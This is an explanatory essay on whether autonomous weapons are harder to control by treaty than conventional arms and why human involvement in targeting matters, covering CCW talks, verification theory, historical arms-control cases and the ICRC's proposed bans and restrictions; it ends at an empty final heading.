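# Arms control for autonomous weapons: whether it is harder than for conventional arms, and why human involvement in targeting matters

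## Autonomous weapons, the three degrees of human involvement, and arms control

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A drone that patrols an area and dives on any radar it detects is autonomous in this sense, but a missile that flies to coordinates entered by an officer is not, however advanced its guidance. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. The treaty's members decide by consensus, and at their Review Conference in November 2026 they gave their expert group two more years. The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that the experts are not due to recommend until 2028 whether any new rules should be legally binding.

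Arms control talks on autonomous weapons are partly about whether a race in these weapons is harder to control than a race in tanks, ships or mines, and partly about how much depends on whether a person approves each attack, supervises it, or plays no part in it. These questions are linked because most proposed rules would regulate the person's role, and on many weapons that role depends on software that nobody can see from outside.

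### The targeting cycle and its critical functions

The targeting cycle has six steps: find, fix, track, select, engage and assess. A person or machine detects an object, locates it, follows it, chooses it for attack, attacks it and checks the result. Machines have long carried out parts of this cycle by themselves, and some parts can be automated without making an autonomous weapon. For example, a drone that flies between waypoints by satellite navigation does part of the finding. The Type-X, an unmanned ground vehicle under development in Estonia, has a "follow me" mode that shifts only the first step to the machine, according to *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a course text from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium.

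The dispute centres on selecting and engaging targets. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in treating these as the critical functions, because most of the consequences under debate come from giving up human control over them. A mistake in finding or tracking does no harm by itself if a person must still choose the target, but when the same software selects and fires, a mistake in selecting does harm before anyone can correct it.

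An autonomous weapon "selects" a target without deliberating. According to the ICRC (2026), once the weapon is activated, inputs from the environment trigger a strike when they fit a generalised target profile. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. With an ordinary guided missile, a person has at least chosen the target.

Some weapons are close to this border. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile receives a target area instead of a target, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The missile searches that area for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings.

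The CCW's expert group uses the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and its working draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines them as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Whether to include "identify" was among the most debated points of a 2025 session, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The worry was that the word could narrow the definition, since a weapon must perform every listed function to be covered. The Chair restored the word and, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, added a subparagraph to address this concern.

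According to a United Nations transcript, he explained at the group's last session of 2026 that a weapon still counts as autonomous if it selects objects from a category itself. He distinguished this from attacking a specific group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. On that reading, a Brimstone missile sent to look for any armoured vehicle falls inside the definition, while the same missile fired at a column its crew has already picked out probably does not.

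### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary places a person in, on or out of the "loop" of decisions that ends in an attack. The definitions go back to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Human Rights Watch did not invent the terms. It presented them as a common division, and it quoted an earlier US Air Force prediction that humans would increasingly be "on the loop". What it supplied was a compact definition of each:

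- Human in the loop: the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- Human on the loop: the weapon does both by itself, under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- Human out of the loop: the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

A weapon with a person on the loop counts as autonomous here because software selects and engages the targets. The Pentagon's official category of "autonomous weapon system" also includes supervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) noted.

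Take one armed drone circling above a road. Its camera picks up a vehicle, and its software labels the vehicle a military truck.

With a person in the loop, the drone sends the picture and the label to an operator and keeps circling. She decides whether to attack this particular vehicle after the drone has detected it. She can use the picture and any other information that has reached the control station, such as a report that the enemy expects a supply convoy, or that villagers have been fleeing along the same road in old army lorries. If she does nothing, the drone does not attack.

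With a person on the loop, the drone begins its attack as soon as the label fits the target profile. The operator may see the same picture and know about the same villagers, but she now has only the time left before impact to decide whether to stop the attack. If she does nothing, the drone destroys the truck.

With the person out of the loop, nobody looks at the picture. The last human decision came before launch, perhaps hours earlier, when a commander used the maps and intelligence he had then to choose the area, the period of operation and the type of vehicle to attack. If news about the villagers arrives after launch, he cannot act on it.

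The human decision therefore moves earlier and covers more, from one vehicle in view to every vehicle that fits a description. Once the operator supervises attacks instead of approving them, doing nothing lets an attack proceed rather than preventing it. This is one reason supervision can differ little from having no human involved. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the person was effectively out of the loop. It thought this could happen with a swarm, where one operator might have to oversee dozens or even hundreds of aircraft. It also quoted Peter W. Singer, a specialist on robotic warfare, as saying that the operator of the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, had half a second to override it.

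The drone's airframe was the same in all three cases, and some real weapons can also operate in all three modes. The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret that can detect a person at 3 kilometres in daylight. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step without a person. Prospective buyers reportedly feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM gave it all three modes. In the human-in-the-loop mode, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot. SIPRI reported in 2017 that, according to DODAAM, all the company's customers used that mode, but the other modes remained available.

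A broken radio link can change the degree of human involvement without anyone choosing to change it. Suppose an enemy jams the link to the drone above the road. If a person is in the loop, the drone cannot receive approval and so cannot attack, unless its programmers have allowed it to continue alone. If a person is on the loop, that person can no longer veto an attack. The drone then either stops, if it was designed to, or carries on as a weapon with nobody in the loop.

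Designers have gone both ways. Published details on Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down projectiles aimed at armoured vehicles, suggest that on an unmanned vehicle it shuts down when communication with the remote operator fails. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, on the other hand, quotes a report of weapons programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". (Article 36 is the organisation that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", the proposed standard that people keep enough understanding, time and power to decide on the use of force.)

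### Phalanx and Harpy

Autonomy in the critical functions is decades old. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles and aircraft, in 1980. It fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. Its control system selects an object as a target if the object is coming closer, its predicted path ends at the ship, and its speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. Guns of this kind are a last line of defence, and SIPRI assumed that they normally run with a person on the loop, meaning that a commander decides to switch the system on, watches it and can stop it. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences of some type, though many of these systems can also run with an operator approving each launch.

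Speed explains much of this. Systems like Trophy, which protect armoured vehicles, have even less time to react than a ship does. A system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was fired from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models that SIPRI examined were designed to detect, track and select incoming projectiles without human approval, because no person could give it in time.

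The Harpy, by contrast, searches for its targets. It is an Israeli loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile. After its 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel developed it to destroy air-defence radars. Once launched, it flies to an area its users have set, circles until its seeker detects a radar signal, and dives on the radar. Nobody supervises the attack. Sauer calls it probably the best example of an existing autonomous weapon, but notes how narrow its task is.

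Two later Israeli models, the Harop and the Harpy NG, let the user choose between the autonomous mode and a mode in which an operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. When Azerbaijan struck six Armenian targets with the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, its forces reportedly kept a human in the loop. Outsiders can rely only on such reports, because the weapon is the same in either mode.

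Not everyone has accepted that these weapons belong in the debate. In 2012 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. It called the Harpy a precursor to them and classed Phalanx and similar defences as "automatic", meaning that they run a programmed sequence in a structured setting. Some governments at the CCW later called their own missile defences "automatic" to keep them out of the talks.

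The definition by function is better because it only requires deciding whether a person selects and engages the target, not how sophisticated a machine must be before it stops being automatic. But it is broad enough to cover both a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea and a drone that hunts people in a town, so a rule based on it has to distinguish between uses.

### Arms races, arms control and conventional arms

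In an arms race, rival states build up or improve their weapons because each fears falling behind the others. In early 2017, SIPRI reviewed the official defence strategies of eleven major arms-producing countries and found no declared race in autonomy. By November 2026, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, was warning of accelerating military investment in artificial intelligence.

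Arms control is the attempt to limit such competition, or the harm the weapons do, by agreement. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it broadly enough to take in every stage from research to use on the battlefield. States can impose limits at several points:

- On access to a technology, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does.
- On development, production and possession, as in the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.
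- On numbers, as in the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which let both sides keep nuclear weapons but capped how many.
- On use, as in the 1907 rule against bombarding undefended cities from the air.

The agreement does not have to be a treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts exports of certain missiles, is not legally binding. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement.

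Some of these limits suit autonomous weapons better than others. A cap on numbers requires objects to count, and a setting that an operator can change is not a countable object. A ban on possession has the same problem if the forbidden weapon and the permitted one are the same turret in different modes. A limit on use can specify the forbidden conduct, such as attacking people with nobody in the loop, but the other side then has to find out what happened in a particular attack.

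Conventional arms are all weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones, from rifles and mines to tanks and warships. The drone above the road is therefore a conventional weapon, and states negotiate over autonomous weapons as conventional weapons under the CCW, whose existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Asking whether autonomous weapons are harder to control than conventional arms therefore means comparing them with other conventional arms that a treaty can define by their visible hardware.

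The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990 and now defunct, relied on defining and counting military hardware. Sauer objects to repeating this method for autonomous weapons because almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions, and nobody can tell by inspecting a weapon from outside how far it depends on a human. Conventional arms control does not always depend on counting or measuring hardware, however. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers designed to blind, without limiting a laser's power.

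One view is that autonomous weapons are inherently harder to control, because an inspection close enough to reveal what the software does would also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Sauer and others reply that states can require meaningful human control over the use of force without having to define and count a class of machines. Russia and the United States, among others, oppose new binding rules, arguing that existing law suffices, ThePrint reported in March 2026. The strongest version of this view holds that the law does not require a person in the loop.

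## The view that autonomous weapons are harder to control by their nature

The case for this view starts with why arms control of any kind is rare. Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power by negotiation and save the money, but they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side's inspectors in. Enough inspectors in enough places would detect cheating at once, so neither side would need to trust the other. A full explanation therefore also has to account for why states refuse inspectors.

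Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control can fail because inspectors learn too much. Someone who checks that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how best to attack it. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains an advantage worth exploiting. Sometimes no level of inspection does both, and the two sides go on arming even if neither intends to cheat.

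Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their clearest case. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Inspectors wanted access to the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the programmes. But Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces, and the Office also guarded him. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

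### The trade-off in a model and in numbers

Coe and Vaynman turn this into a formal model with two states, one of which can secretly invest in a new weapon while the other watches. The watching state notices the investment with probability τ. A deal requires τ to reach some minimum, which is higher if the weapon can be built quickly or would greatly change the balance of power. Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the watching state's prospects in a war, so τ has a maximum too. Above it, the watching state would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

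Surprisingly, a deal would always be possible in the model if each side could check the other's compliance closely without learning anything else of military use. This holds no matter how valuable the weapon is, how quickly it can be built or how tempting it is to cheat.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a state gains 10 from secretly acquiring a banned weapon but loses 40 if it is caught, because its rival rearms or imposes sanctions. If p is the chance of detection, cheating brings the state 10 − 40p on average, so it can expect to lose by cheating only if the chance of detection exceeds 25 per cent.

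Suppose also that the treaty is worth 12 to each side before subtracting the harm from inspections. If it limits tanks, the inspectors count large objects at known depots, and the secrets they pick up harm the inspected state by 2. Each side is still 10 better off than without the treaty. If the treaty limits what a weapon's targeting software may do, the inspectors have to examine the code. They may learn what the weapon looks for and what it overlooks, which would help their own army hide from it. Suppose the inspected state's loss is then 15. Each side would be 3 worse off with the treaty than without it, so neither signs.

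A lighter inspection does not necessarily help. Suppose inspectors see only part of the code, so the loss of secrets reduces the treaty's value to each side by 5, leaving it worth 7 if both comply. If the inspectors now catch only 15 per cent of violations, cheating brings an expected gain of 4 (10 − 40 × 0.15). If satellites alone detected 30 per cent of violations, neither side would need to admit inspectors, and the treaty would keep its full value of 12. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons for this reason. A warship is large and does not look like a merchant ship, so the other side can watch it without the owner's help.

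### Distinguishability, integration and the dead zone

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain which weapons face the worst trade-off by looking at how a technology's military uses relate to its civilian ones. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so being "dual use" does not by itself explain why states have limited some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe divide dual use into distinguishability and integration.

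Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military form of a technology from its civilian form. It depends on:

- physical properties, such as a battleship's heavy armour and large guns;
- whether the military and civilian versions share equipment and production methods;
- where and how states deploy each version;
- how quickly someone can convert one into the other.

If distinguishability is low, a state can cheat in plain sight and its rival needs closer monitoring to catch it.

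Integration, meaning how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy, affects how much an inspection reveals. Nuclear technology has few uses and usually sits apart from other military activity, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. By contrast, inspectors who visited a civilian drone factory to check for banned armed drones could learn how many military drones the country could build in a war, as well as the trade secrets of its commercial models.

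A technology can be high or low on each measure, which gives four combinations. In the table, "few uses" means low integration and "many uses" means high integration.

| Combination | Expected difficulty | Episodes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Slight: states can see violations, and inspections reveal little else | 2 | Long-range missiles from 1970; early space technology |
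| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Moderate: states need close inspection but can tolerate it | 6 | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Moderate: inspection reveals a lot, but states need little of it | 16 | Warships; armoured vehicles; artillery |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses (the "dead zone") | Severe: states need close inspection and cannot tolerate it | 5 | Drones from 2006; cyber weapons; space technology from 1970 |

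Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on all 24 technologies they could identify as distinct weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. They checked their list against the text of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. They then graded each technology as high or low on both measures, which produced 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. For each episode, they examined whether states had agreed on limits, how states monitored those limits, and whether the negotiators had worried about undetected cheating or lost secrets.

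The results fit the theory fairly well. Sixteen episodes, including those for most conventional arms, fall in the zone where weapons are easy to distinguish and widely used. States agreed on some limits in many of these cases. In eight, they relied on their own intelligence without cooperative monitoring, and in others they allowed inspections only at certain places or times. In the dead zone, the only agreement was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems. Besides the three in the table, the dead-zone episodes were motor vehicles and biotechnology since 1953.

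This is the best systematic evidence that some weapons are harder to control than conventional arms. But it covers only five episodes, and the grades depend on judgement when a technology's features conflict. Vaynman and Volpe also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because it was flawed. If a missing treaty and a weak treaty both support the theory, only a strong treaty could count against it.

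Vaynman and Volpe accept that politics also matters. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make agreements possible, according to the New Books Network's summary. A technology's position in the table therefore shows how hard an agreement is to design, but cannot by itself predict whether states will reach one.

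### The failed anti-satellite talks

The attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War provide stronger evidence than the count of episodes, because the negotiators left records of what stopped them. In the 1960s, satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell scientific satellites from armed ones. A 1966 American report on Soviet bombs in orbit concluded that "it would be extremely difficult to conceal such a program." American officials therefore thought their own intelligence could verify compliance with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing strategic weapons in orbit.

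This changed in the 1970s, when both countries developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre close to other objects and dock with them. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Satellites also gained many uses beyond watching nuclear forces, as armies relied on them for navigation and targeting, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, space technology had moved into the dead zone.

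The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. In the first round, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, on the list of banned systems. The Americans replied that they would not use the Shuttle against satellites, but could not find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The Americans, in turn, suspected that the Soviets could hide weapons on satellites. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought the information they revealed could create "an unacceptable risk" to military and civilian space activities.

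Bad relations between the United States and the Soviet Union cannot alone explain why their talks on anti-satellite weapons failed while their talks on missiles succeeded. Some scholars blame the failures on the collapse of détente, the period of better relations that ended with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. But the first anti-satellite talks had stalled well before the invasion, and in June 1979 the two governments signed the SALT II agreement on long-range missiles. They also agreed on detailed inspections of missiles in 1987 and 1991, but never did so for anti-satellite weapons.

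A government that wants to keep a weapon can use verification as an excuse, and the records that Vaynman and Volpe cite are mostly American. The two countries also held back from deployment even though they did not agree on a ban, so a technology in the dead zone may rule out a verifiable treaty without ruling out restraint.

### Why software makes the problem worse

Vaynman and Volpe apply their theory to artificial intelligence. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. AI would also be part of so many weapons and products that states would be unwilling to reveal their algorithms. This would put AI in the dead zone, and they expect efforts to control it to face insurmountable challenges.

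Lamberth and Scharre also think that AI is hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like a submarine. They compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century ban on industrialisation. Civilian companies and researchers do most of the development, and many countries will have access to the technology, so a great many of them would have to join any agreement. Lamberth and Scharre also consider the term "AI" vague.

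This is a good argument against banning military AI as a whole, but a weaker one against banning a particular use. States made rules for submarines, aircraft and poison gas without trying to control engines or chemistry. Some of those rules failed, which Lamberth and Scharre attribute to how the weapons worked in war rather than to difficulty defining them. A rule against attacking people without human approval would similarly leave most military uses of AI unrestricted.

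Another reason is that nobody knows exactly how armies will use AI, so rules written early can miss what matters. Before the First World War, states had banned poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. Germany's first large-scale chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters. A rule on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if it described a design that armies later abandoned. This risk is smaller for established weapons such as the Harpy, whose behaviour is well known, than for large swarms.

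The most serious of the three reasons is the difficulty of verification. An inspector who reads a weapon's code learns only what was installed that day. If the banned capability is software, the state can install it after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre point out that this is much quicker and easier than building another missile or enrichment plant.

In the invented example above, this affects the chance of detection as well as the secrets lost to inspection. Suppose that inspectors would find banned code 40 per cent of the time if it were always on the weapon. If the state removes it before half of the visits, the chance falls to 20 per cent, below the required 25. The treaty would then fail even if both sides were willing to accept the loss of secrets. Inspectors could compensate by monitoring the weapon continuously, but this would give them still more access. The problem is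 much smaller with tanks, because a state cannot produce a thousand extra tanks the day after an inspection.

### Whether the difficulty is inherent

So there are good reasons to think autonomous weapons are harder to control than tanks or warships. These reasons do not show that the difficulty is *inherent*, meaning that it comes from what the weapons are and will last as long as they exist.

The evidence does not cover AI directly. Vaynman and Volpe included only complete weapons and platforms. They left out components such as microprocessors, and technologies such as electricity or stealth that improve other weapons. AI, which they describe as an enabling technology, resembles what they left out. The exclusion was sensible. Most of these technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, and no agreements limit them, so including them would have made the theory look better even though states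 had little reason to limit them in the first place. The conclusion about AI is therefore extrapolated from weapons such as cyber tools and satellites.

Arguments about AI also do not automatically apply to autonomous weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's distinguishability is about telling military things from civilian ones, which is easy for many autonomous weapons. Nobody would mistake the Super aEgis II gun turret for a civilian product. It is harder to tell a permitted mode of the turret from a forbidden one. Coe and Vaynman's theory covers this problem, since they expect a worse trade-off whenever a banned capability closely resembles any unrestricted one, civilian or not. The claim that autonomous weapons are harder to control therefore gets more support from their general argument than from the 29 episodes, although the episode on modern drones is relevant.

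The history of long-range missiles is a more direct challenge to the claim that the difficulty is inherent. In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on these missiles. American intelligence had found the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same rockets and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted extensive inspections of both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By 1971, American intelligence could easily tell the two programmes apart, because the Soviets were putting their missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements of the 1970s limited the missiles.

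Coe and Vaynman instead attribute the same change to better spy satellites, which let each side count missiles without the other's help. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the American estimate of 1971 attributed the improvement to visible differences between the rockets. Both explanations may be partly right, since each side still needed photographs of the silos. Either way, a weapon that states could not control in 1964 became controllable within a decade. Over much the same period, space technology became harder to control.

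Neither change seems likely to make a treaty on autonomous weapons workable. The same turret can operate autonomously or under human supervision, so there is little reason to build physically different versions. Even better satellite images could not show which software setting a weapon is using.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a more promising comparison, because its negotiators changed the inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. The Soviets could have hidden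 some violations, but both sides thought that the checks were good enough and gave away little. In terms of the example, the negotiators had reduced the burden of inspection from about 15 to about 2. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that it may one day be possible to verify how software behaves without revealing the code, which would do the same for autonomous weapons. The difficulty remains until somebody shows that this works on real weapons, but it is a practical problem that could be solved.

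Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology is in the dead zone, states may do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities. Other states would then watch what a weapon does instead of inspecting what it could do. Lamberth and Scharre make a similar proposal, giving the example of rules for how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels. Such rules avoid much of the trade-off, because states don't have to let others inspect their software. But as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, states can respond only after the damage is done.

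The approach works better for some rules on autonomous weapons than for others. Outsiders can often see whether a weapon struck a town or attacked a ship that posed no threat, but they usually cannot tell from the strike whether a person approved it.

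## The view that a rule on human control can work

Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, accepts much of the case that autonomous weapons are hard to control. But he thinks the difficulty applies only to one method of arms control, in which states define a class of hardware and ban it or limit its numbers. States could instead require people to keep control over the use of force, whichever weapon they use. The ICRC, Article 36 and Stop Killer Robots want rules along similar lines. Their views are not fully independent, because Article 36 is a member of Stop Killer Robots and Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which helped found the campaign.

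### A duty instead of a list of weapons

For the first two or three years of the CCW talks, delegates looked for a definition of autonomous weapons. Sauer thinks this was a mistake from the start, because almost any weapon can acquire autonomous functions. A list of autonomous weapons would therefore either omit most of the weapons that could become autonomous or include nearly everything an army owns. The delegates assumed that arms control needs a precisely described object, such as a landmine, and some complained about the missing definition because it gave them a reason to delay.

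The boundaries of an autonomous weapon can also be unclear. At the Dubai Airshow in 2019, the chief of staff of the US Air Force presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship. A satellite detected the ship and passed the data to surveillance aircraft and command posts, which assigned a destroyer to fire a missile. A person made only the decision to fire. If software made that decision too, the attack would be autonomous, but an inspector would still count the same satellite, aircraft and destroyer.

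Sauer therefore wants states to agree on which steps of the targeting cycle a person must perform, and when a machine may perform them instead. This would create a positive duty, which specifies what people must do rather than what a state may not own. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), Sauer still called for a ban, and described banning autonomous weapons and keeping them under human control as two sides of the same coin. By 2021 he considered them different approaches to the problem. To ban autonomous weapons, for example, states would have to agree on whether the Super aEgis II, a gun turret with three modes, is one, whereas a duty of human control would only require them to agree on how its owner may use it.

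If Sauer is right, the main obstacles are language and political will. Diplomats know how to describe hardware but have little practice describing how people and machines should divide a task, and many governments value autonomy in weapons too much to limit it readily. The physical similarity between a permitted weapon and a forbidden one would not prevent states from writing a rule, but it still makes the rule hard to verify, as Sauer acknowledged in 2016.

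### What makes human control meaningful

Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" dates from the end of 2013. Sauer contrasts it with the Pentagon's 2012 policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. An army could decide that in some circumstances the appropriate level is none. Meaningful control rules this out, along with having a person mindlessly press a button whenever a machine presents a target.

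Take the operator who must approve each attack by the drone above the road. For her control to be meaningful, she needs:

- **Predictability:** she knows how the weapon behaves, including which civilian vehicles its software tends to mistake for military trucks.
- **Information:** she can learn enough about this vehicle and its surroundings to judge what the attack would do.
- **Time:** she can think about the information before she has to decide.
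- **Power to intervene:** she can refuse or stop the attack, and the weapon responds before it is too late.

Suppose she sees only the label "military truck" and has two seconds to answer. She is still in the loop, but she cannot find out about the fleeing villagers and has no time to think about them, so her control is not meaningful.

Later accounts add limits on the weapon itself: how large an area it covers, how long it stays active, what it may attack and how often. These limits matter most when nobody approves individual attacks, because the commander then has to judge every possible strike before activating the weapon. Suppose, for illustration, that a civilian lorry resembling the target appears in each square kilometre an average of once every ten hours. A drone searching 2 square kilometres for ten minutes would encounter such a lorry on about one mission in thirty. The same drone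 searching 100 square kilometres for six hours would encounter about 60 per mission. A commander might reasonably rule out a mistake in the first case, but not in the second.

This is why a weapon can be under meaningful control even when a person only supervises it. Sauer gives the example of a frigate whose defences fire only at incoming anti-ship missiles. The crew switches on the autonomous mode for short periods, at sea, where there is little else to hit. He considers this human control "in design and use", although software selects and engages the targets. But when a tank in a city uses artificial intelligence to aim its gun faster, he thinks a person who understands the situation must fire every shell.

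The degrees of human involvement are therefore a poor guide to what the standard permits. The frigate meets the standard with a person on the loop, but a tank gunner who approves every shell without knowing what is around him does not, even though he is in the loop. Sauer concludes that no single standard fits all weapons. Varying the standard by weapon makes the rule more sensible but harder to write down.

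### The ICRC's two bans and its restrictions

The ICRC has called since 2021 for binding rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the details.

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC expects this to affect weapons that use machine learning, especially if they can change their behaviour after activation. It would also affect some swarms because, according to the first edition of the ICRC's paper (2025), complex swarms may show emergent behaviour that a commander can predict only in terms of probabilities. A harder case is a weapon whose image recognition engineers have trained in advance and then frozen. Its behaviour no longer changes, but the engineers may still be unable to explain it.

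The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. A soldier who is a lawful target can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being wounded. To a sensor, someone who lays down a rifle and raises his hands may look much like someone preparing to shoot. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that such weapons could spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. Its proposed wording covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

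The ban prohibits targeting people, but it allows attacks on objects with people inside. An autonomous weapon could still sink a warship with its crew aboard, because its target would be the ship.

All other autonomous weapons would face restrictions:

- They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars, tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day would not qualify, because it might be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike.
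- They could operate only for a limited time, in a limited area, and carry out a limited number of attacks.
- They could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Where this is not feasible, they would need a mechanism to destroy or disable themselves.

The last restriction means that the ICRC does not require a person in the loop, or always even on it.

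According to Sauer, Stop Killer Robots wanted in 2016 to prohibit the development, production and use of autonomous weapons, in order to keep meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions in war, policing and elsewhere. Its website now calls for new international law to ensure human control over force. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*, the campaign welcomed the ICRC's proposal as containing the key components of future legal rules. Article 36 also welcomed the proposal's structure of two bans plus regulation. Stop Killer Robots insists that the rules be legally binding, and its *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) criticised the CCW for not starting to negotiate a treaty.

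The draft that the CCW's experts discussed in August 2026 contained only part of this programme. According to the ICRC, it required human judgement and control, and prohibited using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. But it did not ban targeting people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked for both provisions but accepted the draft as a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

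### Three weapons under the proposal

A gun like the Phalanx would remain legal in its usual role. Its targeting criteria are simple enough for a crew to understand, incoming missiles are military by nature, and a commander can switch the gun off. The ICRC reports that armed forces already supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, and use most of them where there are no civilians. But the Phalanx also shoots at aircraft. If its ship were moored near a civilian airport, the crew would have to turn off the autonomous mode or approve each target.

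The Harpy is a harder case because nobody supervises its attacks. It targets military radars, which the ICRC would allow, and a radar signal is a fairly narrow target profile. Its user would have to keep the search area small and the flight short, and could not send it to a city where a radar stood among apartment blocks. The ICRC would accept an unsupervised attack only if supervision were not feasible, and the Harpy NG's supervised mode suggests that supervision often is feasible. An army could reply that the enemy will jam the radio link. The Harpy's legality would then depend on how much effort an army must make to keep a person in contact with it.

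Sauer's approach may be stricter here than the ICRC's. He says the Harpy operates without human supervision or control, and suggests all targets other than incoming munitions might require more human involvement. Supporters of a human-control rule could therefore disagree about the Harpy, even though they agree about the Phalanx.

The ICRC's proposal would ban a drone that searches for people and attacks them by itself, however accurate it is. Adding a supervisor with a veto would not make the drone legal, since the software would still select whom to attack. The ban would not apply if an operator chose each person the drone attacked, but the operator would need enough information and time for that control to be meaningful.

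A manufacturer could not avoid the ban by having the drone search for pickup trucks instead of the fighters in them. A pickup is not military by nature, and the ICRC warns that a weapon that targets soldiers' utility trucks could easily attack similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

### Is "meaningful" too vague to bind anyone?

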